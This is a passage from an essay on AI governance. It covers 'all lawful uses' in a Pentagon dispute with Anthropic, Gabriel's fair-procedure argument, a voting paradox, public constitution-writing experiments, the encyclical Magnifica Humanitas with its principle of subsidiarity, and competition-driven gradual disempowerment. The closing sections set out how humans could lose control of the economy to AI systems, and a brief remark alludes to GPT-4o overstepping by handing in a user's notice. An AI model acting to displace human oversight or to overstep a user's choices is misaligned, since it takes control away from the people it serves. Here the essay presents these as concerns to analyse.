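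Neither court ruled on who ought to decide whether AI may choose human targets or watch a whole population. A use can be lawful simply because no legislature has considered it, so "all lawful uses" is a less democratic standard than it sounds. The government's claim to authority would be much stronger if Congress had debated these two uses and voted to permit them. Anthropic could still decline to sell AI for them, but it would be refusing uses that elected representatives had approved.

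Every government has lawful authority, including those whose laws allow them to jail their critics. A company that accepted all lawful uses from every government would have to help jail those critics.

### The public

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, wrote the best-known argument for settling these questions through fair procedures, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). It goes roughly like this:

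1. People disagree deeply about what is good and right, and many of the disagreements are reasonable and will not go away.
2. Powerful AI will affect people on every side of them.
3. Anyone who built AI around a single moral doctrine would impose it on people who reasonably reject it, even if the doctrine happened to be true.
4. So the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept as fair, rather than to discover the true morality.

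Gabriel discusses three ways to look for such principles. People could start from ideas that many moral traditions share, such as human rights. They could apply Rawls's test and ask what they would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Someone who might turn out to be the lonely woman, her friend or a shareholder would probably not choose an app that maximises the minutes people spend on it. Or people could combine their actual views by voting or discussion.

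All three have difficulties. Human rights are too general to settle what a chatbot should do at nine in the evening, and people may disagree about what they would choose under Rawls's test. Voting can fail to give an answer at all. Suppose three equal groups rank three rules for how a chatbot should treat a lonely user:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Keep her company | Suggest a friend | Answer only what she asks |
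| Group B | Suggest a friend | Answer only what she asks | Keep her company |
| Group C | Answer only what she asks | Keep her company | Suggest a friend |

Groups A and C prefer keeping her company to suggesting a friend. Groups A and B prefer suggesting a friend to answering only what she asks. But groups B and C prefer answering only what she asks to keeping her company, so every rule loses to another by two to one. If people vote on two rules first and then choose between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

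Real experiments have also left a lot of power with the organisers. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed unsuitable and duplicate statements, kept the ones that won support across groups with different opinions, and turned them into a constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself.

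Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social group, so the participants' rules changed the model's behaviour somewhat.

The project left statements that divided participants out of the constitution. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good above individual rights and others wanted the reverse, but neither statement had enough support across the groups to be included. That is a fair way to find common ground, but a model still has to respond when the two conflict. Anthropic also kept the final say. It trained the public's model for research and did not release it as a product, although it later added a principle from the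 project, about respect for disability rights, to Claude's own constitution.

OpenAI's collective alignment project, reported in August 2025, had a similar structure. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts and gave their reasons. OpenAI compared their judgements with its Model Spec, then adopted some changes to the document and postponed or rejected others. It did not train a model directly on the participants' rankings, so OpenAI decided how much they influenced the model.

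These consultations were useful because they showed the companies where their rules differed from what people wanted, but they did not give the public control. Moral Graph Elicitation would add people's reasons to their votes, but a company would still decide whether to train a model on the result. A company could give the public real authority by letting an independent body choose the participants and write the questions, and by agreeing in advance to follow the results or publish its reasons for not doing so.

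A thousand Americans also can't represent everyone who uses a chatbot, and a fair vote can still go against a minority. If most people found it sensible for a chatbot to mention religion to lonely users, the minority who found it intrusive would need some protection, which Gabriel's appeal to human rights would provide better than another vote.

### Magnifica Humanitas

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which prompted Acemoglu's column on the purpose of AI, divides the authority differently. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's response to the conditions of factory workers.

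The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* rejects the idea that technology is neutral. It holds that a tool reflects the priorities of the people who fund it, design it and decide who gets it, so asking whether people use it well is not enough. Leo XIV (2026), in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, described hearing about algorithms that can block access to healthcare, work and security based on data tainted by prejudice. A clerk who honestly followed such an algorithm's advice would still turn people away unfairly.

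He called for AI to be "disarmed", meaning freed from the logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. He compared this to nuclear disarmament and said people could direct AI towards the common good only if its designers and those it affects worked together, in poor countries as well as rich ones.

The encyclical's main guide to who should decide is subsidiarity, an older principle of Catholic social teaching. It places each decision as close as possible to the people affected, and a larger body should step in only when a smaller one can't manage. The woman would choose her own bedtime. Teachers, parents and pupils would decide how their school uses chatbots, and a national government would set safety rules for products sold nationwide. An advantage over choosing one candidate for everything is that the size of the group deciding matches the number of people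 affected.

The present arrangement is unusual because a few companies, mostly in California, set defaults for people all over the world who have almost no say in the decision.

Subsidiarity works less well when a problem crosses borders. If one country decided, after a careful public debate, to allow AI models that help anyone design viruses, people in every country would bear the risk. If a country banned manipulative companion apps, its teenagers could still use one from abroad. Under subsidiarity, these decisions should move up to an international body, but no such body can compel the most powerful countries, so they would have to agree among themselves. Nuclear treaties show that rivals can sometimes do this, although inspectors can count missiles more easily than copies of a program.

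Subsidiarity doesn't clearly favour either side in the Pentagon dispute. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Catholic theologians urged the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that Anthropic's position fits Catholic teaching. Leo's concern about weapons that people can barely control supports the limit on autonomous warfare. But Anthropic is no closer than the Pentagon to the people such a weapon might kill. Under subsidiarity, those people, or at least somebody who speaks for them, would also have a say.

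### When competition decides

All of these proposals assume that somebody will be able to choose. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, doubts this will last. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and run factories better than people can, even people with AI to help them. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to withdraw. If the same thing happens throughout the economy, people could lose control of it without any machine rebelling or anybody wanting that outcome.

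Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One lets AI make its decisions and grows by 10% a year, while the other has people review them and grows by 5%. After 20 years the second firm would have about 28% of their combined business, and after 50 years about 9%. Most of the market would end up without human review, even if the second firm's managers never changed their minds about it.

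Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by oil can often ignore its citizens, and AI could put many governments in a similar position. If people's work no longer mattered much, strikes would lose their force, and votes might eventually lose theirs too. The firms that gained from this could then use their money to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

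One reply is that people don't control the world now; no committee decided, for example, that cities should fill with cars. Ball accepts that there is no "we" in charge, but he points out that people still have something to lose, because no other species seriously competes with them for control over resources. Others think that people might be better off if wise and kindly machines ran things. Ball answers that a neighbour's better judgement doesn't take away a person's standing as a citizen. For a similar reason, good advice gave neither GPT-4o nor Appiah the right to hand in the woman's notice. Ball is also impatient with people who call AI a mere tool without real understanding, since he thinks this belief encourages complacency.

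A more practical reply is that laws can change what competition rewards. Factories used to compete partly by employing children, until governments banned it. If the law required every firm to have a person approve its largest decisions, no firm would lose customers to a domestic rival for doing so. That person would have to review the decisions, not just sign them. Firms abroad might not face the same rule, so the strength of this reply depends on agreements between countries.

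The Pentagon dispute gives a little evidence about how much competition hurts firms that limit the use of their technology. Anthropic kept its limits and lost its military contracts, and it claims that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in missed business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The same article reports that on 19 November Anthropic completed the largest stock market listing to date, raising $81.3 billion. So a firm can sometimes refuse a powerful customer and still prosper. But Anthropic's refusal does not stop the military from buying what it wants from a competitor.

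Ball compares people in such a future to passengers in a very comfortable car who have no control over where it is going. A taxi passenger, though, chooses the destination and can ask to get out. The woman could let her app book every dinner and still decide whom to eat with. A shopkeeper whose rivals have all handed their shops over to software has less freedom. Even if he owns the software and can switch it off, he may go out of business if he does.
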